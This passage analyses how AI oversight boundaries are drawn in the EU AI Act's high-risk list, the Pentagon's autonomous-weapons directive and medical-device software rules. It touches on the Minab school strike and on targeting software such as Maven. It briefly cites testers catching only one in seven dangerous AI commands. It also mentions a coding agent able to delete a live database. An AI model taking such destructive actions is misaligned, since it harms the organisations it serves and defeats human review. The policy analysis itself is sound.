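The evidence on reviewers supports the Commission. If sign-off could lower a system's risk class, a maker could avoid the Act's requirements on data, testing and accuracy by adding a human reviewer. That reviewer might catch only one in seven harmful decisions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands.

Three borderline cases from the draft show how small a change can move a system across the boundary:

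- At an automated border gate, software compares a traveller's face with the photo stored in the passport. This only verifies identity, so it is not high-risk. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it becomes remote biometric identification.
- Software that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt. It is high-risk if it chooses the necessary qualifications itself, because they affect who can get the job.
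- Software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, and shows the results to nobody else, is not on the list. An employment agency's software that recommends vacancies to jobseekers is.

The last pair could run on the same code. The Commission distinguishes them by who controls the software, which makes sense if the aim is to protect applicants from organisations with power over them. But a jobseeker who never sees a suitable vacancy loses the same opportunity whoever controls the software.

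Makers can't yet rely on these readings. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines, and the Commission published its draft more than three months late. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December it did not appear to have adopted one. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

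### What the high-risk label requires

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and make sure it keeps logs. The maker must also comply with Article 14 on human oversight. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows that the Omnibus left that article unchanged. It still requires only that people be able to oversee the system, not that anyone approve its decisions.

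Makers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. They have to give people the abilities needed for oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", so regulators will need a way to judge whether a maker has done enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes options that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out how many bad decisions people stop takes an experiment. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of bad decisions that people must catch.

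Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 14 requires human sign-off. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the system's logs must identify those people. If each of two checkers wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. More would get past if both found the same faces confusing, and a second checker who just followed the first would add nothing. EU or national law can drop the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems.

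The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one of the standards in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

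Many systems will not have to comply even then. The rules will cover a system already on the market only if its maker significantly changes the design. The exemption extends to new copies of the same system, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a ranking tool in November 2027 could sell the same tool to new customers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

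### A recruitment tool that sorts, ranks and rejects

A hypothetical retailer receives 500 applications for ten shop manager jobs. It buys a recruitment tool, and the maker adds a function each year.

| Version | What the tool does | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sorts | Turns CVs into searchable text and files them by vacancy | Listed use, but exempt; the maker documents and registers it |
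| 2. Ranks | Scores how well each applicant fits the job and puts the best first | High-risk |
| 3. Rejects | Sends a refusal to everyone below a certain score | High-risk |

A recruitment tool becomes high-risk when it starts to rank applicants. The Commission's draft exempts software that organises CVs in a database, because it doesn't materially affect who gets the job. A fit score does affect who gets the job, and it is also profiling, because it evaluates a personal aspect of each applicant. Either reason is enough to rule out the exemption, even if recruiters are free to ignore the ranking.

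In Version 2, the sorting function also loses its exemption because it feeds the ranking, and the Commission assesses connected parts as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision. The maker could not avoid this by selling the sorter and the ranker as separate modules that work together.

The tool's classification stays the same when it begins to reject people. Ranking can have nearly the same effect as rejection, though an applicant would probably see being turned down by a machine as the biggest of the three changes. If recruiters spend three minutes on each application, reading all 500 takes 25 hours, while reading the top 50 takes two and a half. With version 2, they may never look at the other 450 applicants, even though the tool hasn't rejected them.

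The duties can still grow with version 3, because Article 14 ties oversight to a system's level of autonomy. A tool that sends refusals by itself should therefore need stronger measures than one that only ranks applicants. For example, the maker might let recruiters hold back a batch of refusals or show them a sample of low-scoring applicants. The Act does not require a person to approve each refusal. Any such requirement would come from the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and whose preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

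### How consistently people can apply the list

In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems under drafts of the Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not tell for the other 40%. Those figures are mostly of historical interest now that lawmakers have settled the text, including the four conditions for the exception, and the Commission has drafted examples for every area. The survey also measured how often one group was unsure, not how often several groups would disagree. Testing consistency directly would mean having several assessors separately classify the same product descriptions and counting how often they agree.

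The recruitment examples in the Commission's draft suggest that almost any assessor who had read it would classify an applicant-scoring tool as high-risk and an interview scheduler as exempt. Search tools are harder to classify. The draft exempts software that puts CVs into a database for recruiters to search, but it treats as high-risk a sourcing tool that gives recruiters a shortlist based on criteria they enter, such as years of experience. A CV database that lists the best matches first fits both descriptions fairly well, so two careful lawyers could classify it differently.

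The Commission's drafters seem to have made a mistake with the CV database, which they exempt as a narrow procedural task while citing the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The database is exempt on either ground, but makers will have to state the right condition when they register.

### Too wide and too narrow

The best argument for the list is that a company can read it before writing any code. A company planning to score borrowers knows that its system will be high-risk and can budget for that. In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers did the work of classifying all credit-scoring systems up front, which saves banks and regulators from arguing about each one. The same list applies in every member state.

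The list also has democratic authority. The directly elected European Parliament adopted it together with the Council, which consists of ministers from national governments. Software companies have useful knowledge about error rates, but whether a wrongly refused loan matters more than a wrongly ranked search result is a question about what people owe each other. It is better for elected lawmakers to answer it than for the company selling the software.

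The list still leaves companies with some uncertainty, though. A company that had prepared for August 2026 got confirmation only weeks beforehand that the date had moved. It is usually easy to tell whether a use is on the list, but the exception depends on whether the system "materially" influences a decision, a standard that requires judgment in each case. A clear answer is least likely for companies with minor or supporting tools, which would benefit most from having one.

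Critics can fairly call the list too wide, because it covers systems regardless of how much harm each one can do. Under the draft, a website that ranks self-employed tradespeople for consumers is high-risk, since the ranking affects their access to work. A village website that ranks three window cleaners would seem to get the same label as software that screens applicants for a national employer. Lawmakers accepted a similar criticism of the product route when they narrowed the definition of a safety component in the Omnibus.

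The same regulation contains evidence that the list is too narrow. Lawmakers wrote that AI tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences, which are outside the high-risk class, can restrict people's rights or keep certain groups from public services. They gave this example to explain why more companies should be allowed to use sensitive data to detect bias, but they did not add the tools to the list.

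The list has other gaps. Under the draft, a lender's system does not become high-risk by assessing a company owner who personally backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. No listed use clearly covers software like the child protection algorithm that Grimon and Mills studied. A coding agent that can delete a company's live database is not on the list either, because the list is about harm to people's health, safety and rights.

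Lawmakers addressed the size of the stakes in Article 7, which governs changes to the list. It requires the Commission to consider how severe a harm is, how many people it could affect, how much they depend on the outcome and how easily that outcome could be reversed. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. But the Commission applies these criteria to whole categories of use, and makers don't apply them when classifying individual products.

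A more accurate boundary would have to depend on what each system does to people, which would make it much less predictable than the list. That is probably not worth it if the aim is to decide which makers must build systems that people can oversee. Under the list, the window cleaners' website would face some unnecessary paperwork, and lawmakers could add permit tools later. The list is much less useful for deciding which decisions need human sign-off, because a bank's credit-scoring system has the same label whether it approves a €200 overdraft or refuses a family's mortgage.

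## Boundaries drawn by what the machine does: the Pentagon's autonomy directive

The Pentagon classifies a weapon by whether it chooses its own targets once activated, regardless of how much damage it can do. A small drone that chooses its own targets has to go through the department's most demanding review, while a cruise missile that destroys a crowded building can skip it because an officer chose the building.

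The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The latest public version took effect on 25 January 2023.

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Its categories of weapon depend on who does that:

- *Semi-autonomous.* An operator selects the targets, and the weapon engages only those.
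- *Autonomous.* Once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further input from an operator.
- *Operator-supervised autonomous.* The weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end the engagement. This is a kind of autonomous weapon, because the power to stop a machine does not change who chose the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon may, on its own, track objects, identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the point of impact, as long as the operator selects each target. Even some "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to an object only after launch are semi-autonomous. Their crews follow procedures meant to ensure that, when the missile's sensor switches on, it will detect only the targets they chose. Whether such a missile counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends on the crew's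 training as well as the missile's design.

Operators can also select a group without picking out each member, but it must be a particular group, such as a certain flight of enemy aircraft, and not a type of target. A drone counts as a semi-autonomous weapon when an operator sends it against "that column of tanks" and as an autonomous one when the operator sends it against "any tank of this model in the valley."

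### The route to senior review

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. It gives no reasons for these exclusions. Excluding mines is odd given how the directive defines autonomy, since a mine goes off under whoever steps on it, without an operator's decision.

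For weapons that the directive does cover, a flow chart sets out four questions. A weapon needs no senior review if the answer to any of them is yes:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover it, or does the military intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Does it defend crewed vehicles and vessels, or bases with people in them, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, while an operator supervises and it fires only at materiel?
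3. Does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, again under supervision and only against materiel?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel?

Apart from weapons approved earlier, the directive exempts only these four uses. Materiel means equipment rather than people, though an aircraft or boat that the weapon destroys may have a crew aboard.

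The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for ships and bases because it does not mention fast or massed attacks. Read literally, it would let a system guarding a robot boat fire on a single slow vessel without senior review, while the same system guarding a crewed ship would need approval.

If every answer is no, three officials must all approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, which means operational use rather than tests or exercises. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

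The officials can judge only a design and plans before development, but they have to verify results before the weapon is fielded. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. Lawyers must have finished their review, and somebody must be ready to monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

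Exempt weapons don't need this review, but the rest of the directive still applies to them. They must undergo testing and a legal review, and their designs must allow for human judgment. The directive also requires the Pentagon's acquisition office to make weapons programmes document their reasons for claiming an exemption.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need if any one of the four officials who conduct the review requests it. The waiver does not lift the requirements for testing, legal review or human judgment. But the directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, sets stricter terms for another kind of waiver. An agency needs this waiver to keep a contract with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. It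 lasts a year at most, and the agency must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

### A human in the loop is not required

The belief that the directive requires a human in the loop, which Colonel Pelini expressed in 2021, persists at the Pentagon. In a June 2026 NOTUS article, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cited the directive to support the claim that a person has "always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous systems. However, the directive's exemptions for defensive weapons assume that some machines will fire without first getting human approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

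The directive requires that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that people are involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. Suppose a commander studies an area, concludes that every radar in it belongs to the enemy, and releases a radar-hunting drone there for two hours. That commander has exercised judgment over the use of force, although nobody will approve the strike itself. If the drone can't keep to the time and area the commander intended, it has to break off or get more input from an operator.

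Approving a weapon in advance avoids much of what makes people bad at approving single actions. The three officials don't have to answer dozens of prompts a day, and they have test results, lawyers and a working group of specialists to help them. One careful review can improve thousands of later engagements. But the officials cannot know that somebody will park an ambulance beside the radar. Only a person looking at the target, or a machine that can recognise an ambulance, could notice it.

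### What is known about its use

In 2019 the Pentagon said that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review. CSIS reported that this was still true in 2022. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. Just Security knew of no reports that US forces had fielded an offensive weapon of this kind, but it also knew of no direct official denial. It said that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon.

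The silence could mean that no weapon has needed review, or that reviews have happened in secret. Senior review looks demanding on paper, but in either case nobody outside the government can tell how often the reviewers reject a weapon or demand changes.

Congress has given itself better access to information than the public has. Under the defence act for fiscal 2024, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added a duty to notify Congress of any waiver of the directive's requirements. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the same section also extends the reporting provisions to legal reviews.

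The duty to notify makes it harder to use waivers to get around the boundary quietly. But it doesn't give Congress a veto, so the deputy secretary can still grant a waiver that the committees dislike.

### A drone, a ship and a list of targets

Small changes in how people use a weapon can move it across the boundary, even when the hardware stays the same.

| Case | Who selects the target | Senior review |
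|---|---|---|
| A drone attacks one vehicle that its operator chose | Operator | Not needed |
| The same drone searches for any vehicle of that model | Machine | Needed |
| A crewed ship's defence system fires at a salvo of incoming missiles under supervision | Machine | Not needed, because the use is exempt |
| The same system hunts for boats far from the ship | Machine | Needed |
| Software proposes targets and an officer approves each one | Officer | Not needed |

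A loitering munition is a drone that can circle over an area before it dives on a target and explodes. Operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American model, until the final dive. According to Just Security, these versions could keep pursuing a target the operator had selected even if they lost their data link. A weapon used in that way is semi-autonomous. If engineers add a mode in which the weapon finds its own targets, it needs senior review even if its operators expect to use only the old mode, because the exemption is for weapons with no mode meant to work autonomously.

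Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but that militaries field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. The directive requires commanders to get approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that isn't exempt. The boundary for such a weapon therefore depends on people obeying an order, which they might not do under the pressure of war.

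The boundary can also blur when time passes between spotting a target and reaching it. In another example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The brigade chose a specific target group, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank covers ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. A drone searching that circle has to identify which tanks came from the original formation, which is very close to selecting a target.

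The exemption is easier to justify for a ship's missile defence. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If eight arrive together, an officer who had to approve each shot would have about six seconds per missile, without allowing any time for the interceptors to fly, so requiring sign-off would make the ship easier to sink. The targets are also easier to tell apart from civilians than those of most weapons, since few harmless objects fly at a warship at that speed. However, the exemption means that some of the weapons most certain to fire without human sign-off are also exempt from senior review.

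### Software that proposes targets

In the last case in the table, software combines satellite images, intercepted signals and drone video into a list of proposed targets. An officer approves a target, and a separate weapon strikes it. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is software for intelligence and targeting, and the deputy secretary of defense made it a formal, long-term programme in March 2026.

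Such software can avoid senior review in two ways. It may not count as a weapon system, in which case the directive doesn't apply. If it does count, the officer's approval makes it semi-autonomous, because a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets and point them out to an operator.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should explicitly cover software. The current definition depends on whether a system can select and engage targets, not on what it is made of. But people apply it to the drone or missile that delivers the explosion, even though the software commanding the drone increasingly selects the target. CSIS expects that such software will soon select and engage targets without an operator in the loop. It would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding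 one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The war in Ukraine provides most of the evidence. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and one small attack drone may need three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to strike. An army that wants to use many drones cannot staff them all at that rate, so it needs software to coordinate them and, eventually, to take over some of the decisions. CSIS wants the United States to adopt autonomy faster, with definitions that cover the software.

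The proposed definition would close only part of the gap. It would bring in software that orders strikes by itself, but software that waits for an officer's approval would be semi-autonomous and so still exempt from senior review. As a weapon system, that software would have to meet the directive's requirements on testing, training and clear controls, which apply to semi-autonomous weapons too. But the directive doesn't set a minimum time for the officer's decision or specify how much evidence the officer must see. An officer who approves a target every few seconds could satisfy the definition while providing only nominal review.

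CSIS also suggests that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That is much broader than its own definition. It could include software that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. If the three officials had to review all such software, they would have little time left for weapons.

Just Security published a more cautious proposal on 24 July 2026, arguing that the definitions need an update, not an overhaul. Under the proposal, the Pentagon would explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, which would help with the scattered tanks. It would also decide where "agentic warfare" belongs, the company Scale AI's term for systems that plan and carry out several steps of an operation and propose courses of action to commanders.

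The two positions are more similar than they seem. Just Security also expects autonomy to move from individual weapons to networks of connected systems, and warns that this could strain the current definitions. One advantage of its approach is that it keeps categories officers already know. But putting software in the right category would not ensure that the person approving its recommendations could spot a bad one, and neither approach offers much help with that.

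### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 produced the hardest case so far. In its early days, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. It killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). NOTUS describes the strike as a mistake and says the school had been labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The US military used Maven in the campaign and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

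The role of AI in this strike remains disputed. US officials quoted in the press have blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, even though Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

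If software did propose the school as a target and an officer approved it, the directive probably would not have required senior review of the weapon or the software. The weapon would have struck a target that a person had selected, and the software would have been either outside the directive or exempt from review. A rule requiring a human in the loop would not have prevented the strike either, because the officer's approval would have satisfied it.

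Whether that person caught the mistake would then depend on what they could see. If the database wrongly listed the building as military, an officer who checked the proposal against the same database would have found a match. A recent satellite image or a colleague who knew the area might have revealed the mistake, but a second signature based on the same record would not have.

The pace of the campaign may have mattered too. With a thousand targets in 24 hours, one team approving them all in turn would have had about 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour. The number of teams is not public, and planners may have approved many of the targets before the war began. Knowing these details would help more in judging the quality of the review than knowing that somebody approved the strike.

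AI may also have made no difference. Human analysts working from the same outdated record could have chosen the same building, and armies hit the wrong buildings long before they had targeting software. If investigators find that this happened, the remedy would be to keep target records up to date, however the directive defines autonomy. If they find that the software proposed targets faster than officers could check them, there would be a strong case for limiting how many targets one person may approve in an hour, which the 2023 directive does not do.

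### The overdue update

About three months after the war began, the White House issued NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered an annual review. The annual review is new for this policy, whose first version and 2023 text were more than ten years apart.

The memorandum did not specify any change to the definitions, the exemptions or the senior review. It tied the update to general aims that can conflict. The White House wants national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI, but it also wants AI systems to be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This form of human oversight does not require human sign-off.

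As of early December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the last public one. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have changed the directive without releasing it, in which case the law would still require it to tell the defence committees.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that the current version was written to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about the update, because he expects the military to want weapons that work reliably. He would rather have Congress put the human role in decisions about force into law. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared the Pentagon would move too fast, and said taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war.

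The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for the military's drone forces should start operating by 1 October 2027. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon body, began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the department requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027, according to CSIS. It is practical for three senior officials to study each weapon when hardly any come to them. If dozens of new weapons or major modifications arrived every year, the officials would have to spend less time on each or make the developers wait, and the waiver would become more tempting.

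### The defence bill

Part of what Horowitz wants was already in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026. The draft would write the existing senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it simply by reissuing the directive. It would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

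That phrase could mean very little, since a commander can be responsible for a strike without having approved its target. The accompanying requirements are more concrete. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, and it would have to give them enough data to do so. The draft also encourages the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It would leave much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

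The draft would ban using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. According to NOTUS, it would also forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States.

The bill's provision on planning may be the most important one for software like Maven. As NOTUS describes it, the military could not use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would apply to software that proposes targets, even if no one calls it a weapon. But according to NOTUS, the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve, so an officer's quick approval might be enough.

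None of this had become law by late July. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in mid-July because of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but that version still needed the Senate's approval (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The bill had probably not passed by the end of November either. A Pentagon memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent's outlet, still allowed for the possibility that Congress would not legislate for the robotics and autonomous systems command in the Senate committee's draft.

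## Boundaries drawn by risk class: medical device software

Medical device regulators sort products into classes based first on how badly a product could hurt a patient, whereas the Pentagon classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. For software, many medical device regulators also consider how much of the decision the clinician still makes.

In US law, the classification also depends on whether the clinician can check the software's reasoning. If so, the software might not count as a medical device, in which case its maker can sell it without review by the FDA.

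### The three US classes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, uses three classes.

| Class | Example | What the maker must do before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressor | Follow general rules on registration, manufacturing and labelling; most products need no FDA review |
| II (moderate risk) | Powered wheelchair | Follow the general rules and any special ones for that type of device, and usually show that it is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market |
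| III (high risk) | Implanted pacemaker | Give the FDA enough scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, to approve the device as safe and effective |

Most AI software that reads medical scans is in class II. Its makers can often show that it is equivalent to an earlier product by comparing the accuracy of the two, without showing that patients do better. A device with no precedent needs a different type of review.

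A device's class determines what its maker has to do before selling it, but does not require a clinician to sign off on its output. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, as a class II device. The software gives its result without a clinician interpreting the image. Doctors may still check a device's output because of hospital policy, professional standards or fear of a lawsuit.

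### The international grid for software

A faulty pacemaker harms a patient directly, while software usually does harm through what somebody does with its output. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, therefore designed a separate grid for software. IMDRF (2014) crossed the seriousness of the patient's condition with the part that the output plays in the decision:

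- *Treat or diagnose.* Somebody will use the output to take immediate or near-term action.
- *Drive clinical management.* The output guides the next test or treatment, for example by predicting a patient's risk or picking up early signs of a disease.
- *Inform clinical management.* The output sets out options or gathers information, and will not trigger immediate or near-term action.

The grid has four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). EU guidance assigns the classes in brackets to the same cells.

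| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (EU class III) | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) |
| Serious | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |
| Non-serious | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |

A situation is critical if the patient could die or suffer lasting disability without accurate or timely care. Moving one column to the right usually lowers the category by one, because the clinician does more of their own thinking before the output affects the patient. The reduction is the same whether the clinician has an hour to think or ten seconds.

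Regulators rarely use these categories on their own. According to Greenlight Guru's *SaMD classification*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, they are mainly useful in Europe, where official guidance maps them to the EU's classes. The FDA's guidance refers manufacturers to the grid, but the grid does not determine a product's US class.

### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of ordinary class I software certify it themselves, while software in any higher class needs an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. For class III, the notified body examines more of the technical documents, and the maker normally has to run a clinical investigation.

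Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or IIb if a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I, but hardly any medical software ends up there, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*.

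The text of Rule 11 classifies software by how much harm a decision could do, without distinguishing software that drives the decision from software that informs it. The guidance adds this distinction, but it makes little difference to low-risk products because the six lowest cells in the grid all lead to class IIa.

In December 2025 the European Commission tried to put more software in class I. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make class I the default and add the terms "drive" and "inform" to the law. But one exception puts software for "a non-serious situation" in class IIa, and others cover critical and serious situations, so the default would apply to almost nothing. Gleiss Lutz and COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health software, both identified this problem.

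COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) also points out that the exceptions overlap and that the highest matching class applies. A tool that merely informs doctors in a critical situation would match the exception for class IIa. If the situation carries a risk of death, the tool could also match the exception for class III, which does not mention what the output is for. Read literally, the proposal could therefore put the tool in class III, the highest class, even though the drafters apparently wanted it in class IIa.

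COCIR would replace "drive" and "inform" with a test of whether a health professional oversees the output. Without oversight, software would be in class III for critical situations, class IIb for serious ones and class I for non-serious ones. With oversight, software for critical and serious situations would be in class IIa, and software for non-serious situations would still be in class I.

COCIR argues that regulators can check oversight in practice by finding out whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it and can reject it. It also complains that the Commission's version would let makers choose a lower risk class by writing "informing" into the intended purpose. But COCIR's own wording depends on whether the output is "intended to be used with healthcare professional oversight", which a maker could write just as easily. COCIR says oversight should be clinically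 meaningful, but it left that condition out of its proposed rule. Its members would also benefit from the lower risk classes.

The current Rule 11 still applies. The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version of the reform that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council must also agree before the rule can change.

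### How a device class leads to the AI Act

Under the AI Act's product route, a medical AI system is high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment by a notified body. Almost all medical software is in class IIa or above and needs this assessment, so the law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that most AI-enabled devices are automatically high-risk. Some self-certified class I devices may fall outside this route, although Annex III also lists a few health uses, such as triage of emergency patients.

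The class boundary that matters most for the AI Act is the one between I and IIa; the difference between IIa and III has no effect. If lawmakers moved a type of software from class IIa to class I, it would no longer need a notified body and would normally leave the product route, without any amendment to the AI Act. COCIR's version of Rule 11 would move all software used in non-serious situations to class I, even if no professional oversaw it.

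EU lawmakers considered weakening the link in 2026 but decided to keep it. The Commission had proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. Parliament had supported a similar move, and device makers had lobbied for one. In the Digital Omnibus, the EU moved only machinery. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the device industry's response, attributes the exemption for industrial AI to pressure from Germany and says medical companies did not get what they wanted.

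The industry did get a compromise. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where makers of AI in regulated products can skip particular AI Act duties because product law already gives equal or better protection. The duties it may limit include human oversight under Article 14. Device law has rules on usability and instructions but no close equivalent to Article 14, so the Commission would find it hard to justify a complete exemption from it.

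The proposal to change Rule 11 also included the move that lawmakers rejected in the Omnibus, so they could reopen the issue while they finish the device reform.

### When software is not a device

In the United States, Congress removed some software from device law altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps professionals to decide about a patient's care. It is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

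1. *It does not process medical images, signals or patterns.* A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable as input, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern.
2. *It displays, analyses or prints medical information.* This includes a patient's symptoms and test results as well as studies and treatment guidelines.
3. *It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.* Software that advises patients or their families does not qualify, and neither does software that is meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement.
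4. *It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently.* The maker must not intend professionals to rely primarily on the recommendation when they diagnose or treat a patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how makers can meet the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that makers name the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also show how its logic applies to the particular patient and warn if information is missing. Makers can keep the algorithm proprietary if they explain enough.

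In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after an annual mammogram. It works from the radiologist's report, there is no urgency, and its maker trained it on 100,000 cases. The FDA still considers it a device because it does not adequately disclose which information it used or which factors most influenced its suggestions.

Apart from the treatment of urgent decisions, none of the criteria depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient can qualify as a non-device if it identifies the studies behind the ranking. Software that diagnoses a sinus infection from a person's voice is a device because it analyses a signal. The three classes sort products by risk, but a product can be excluded from all three for other reasons.

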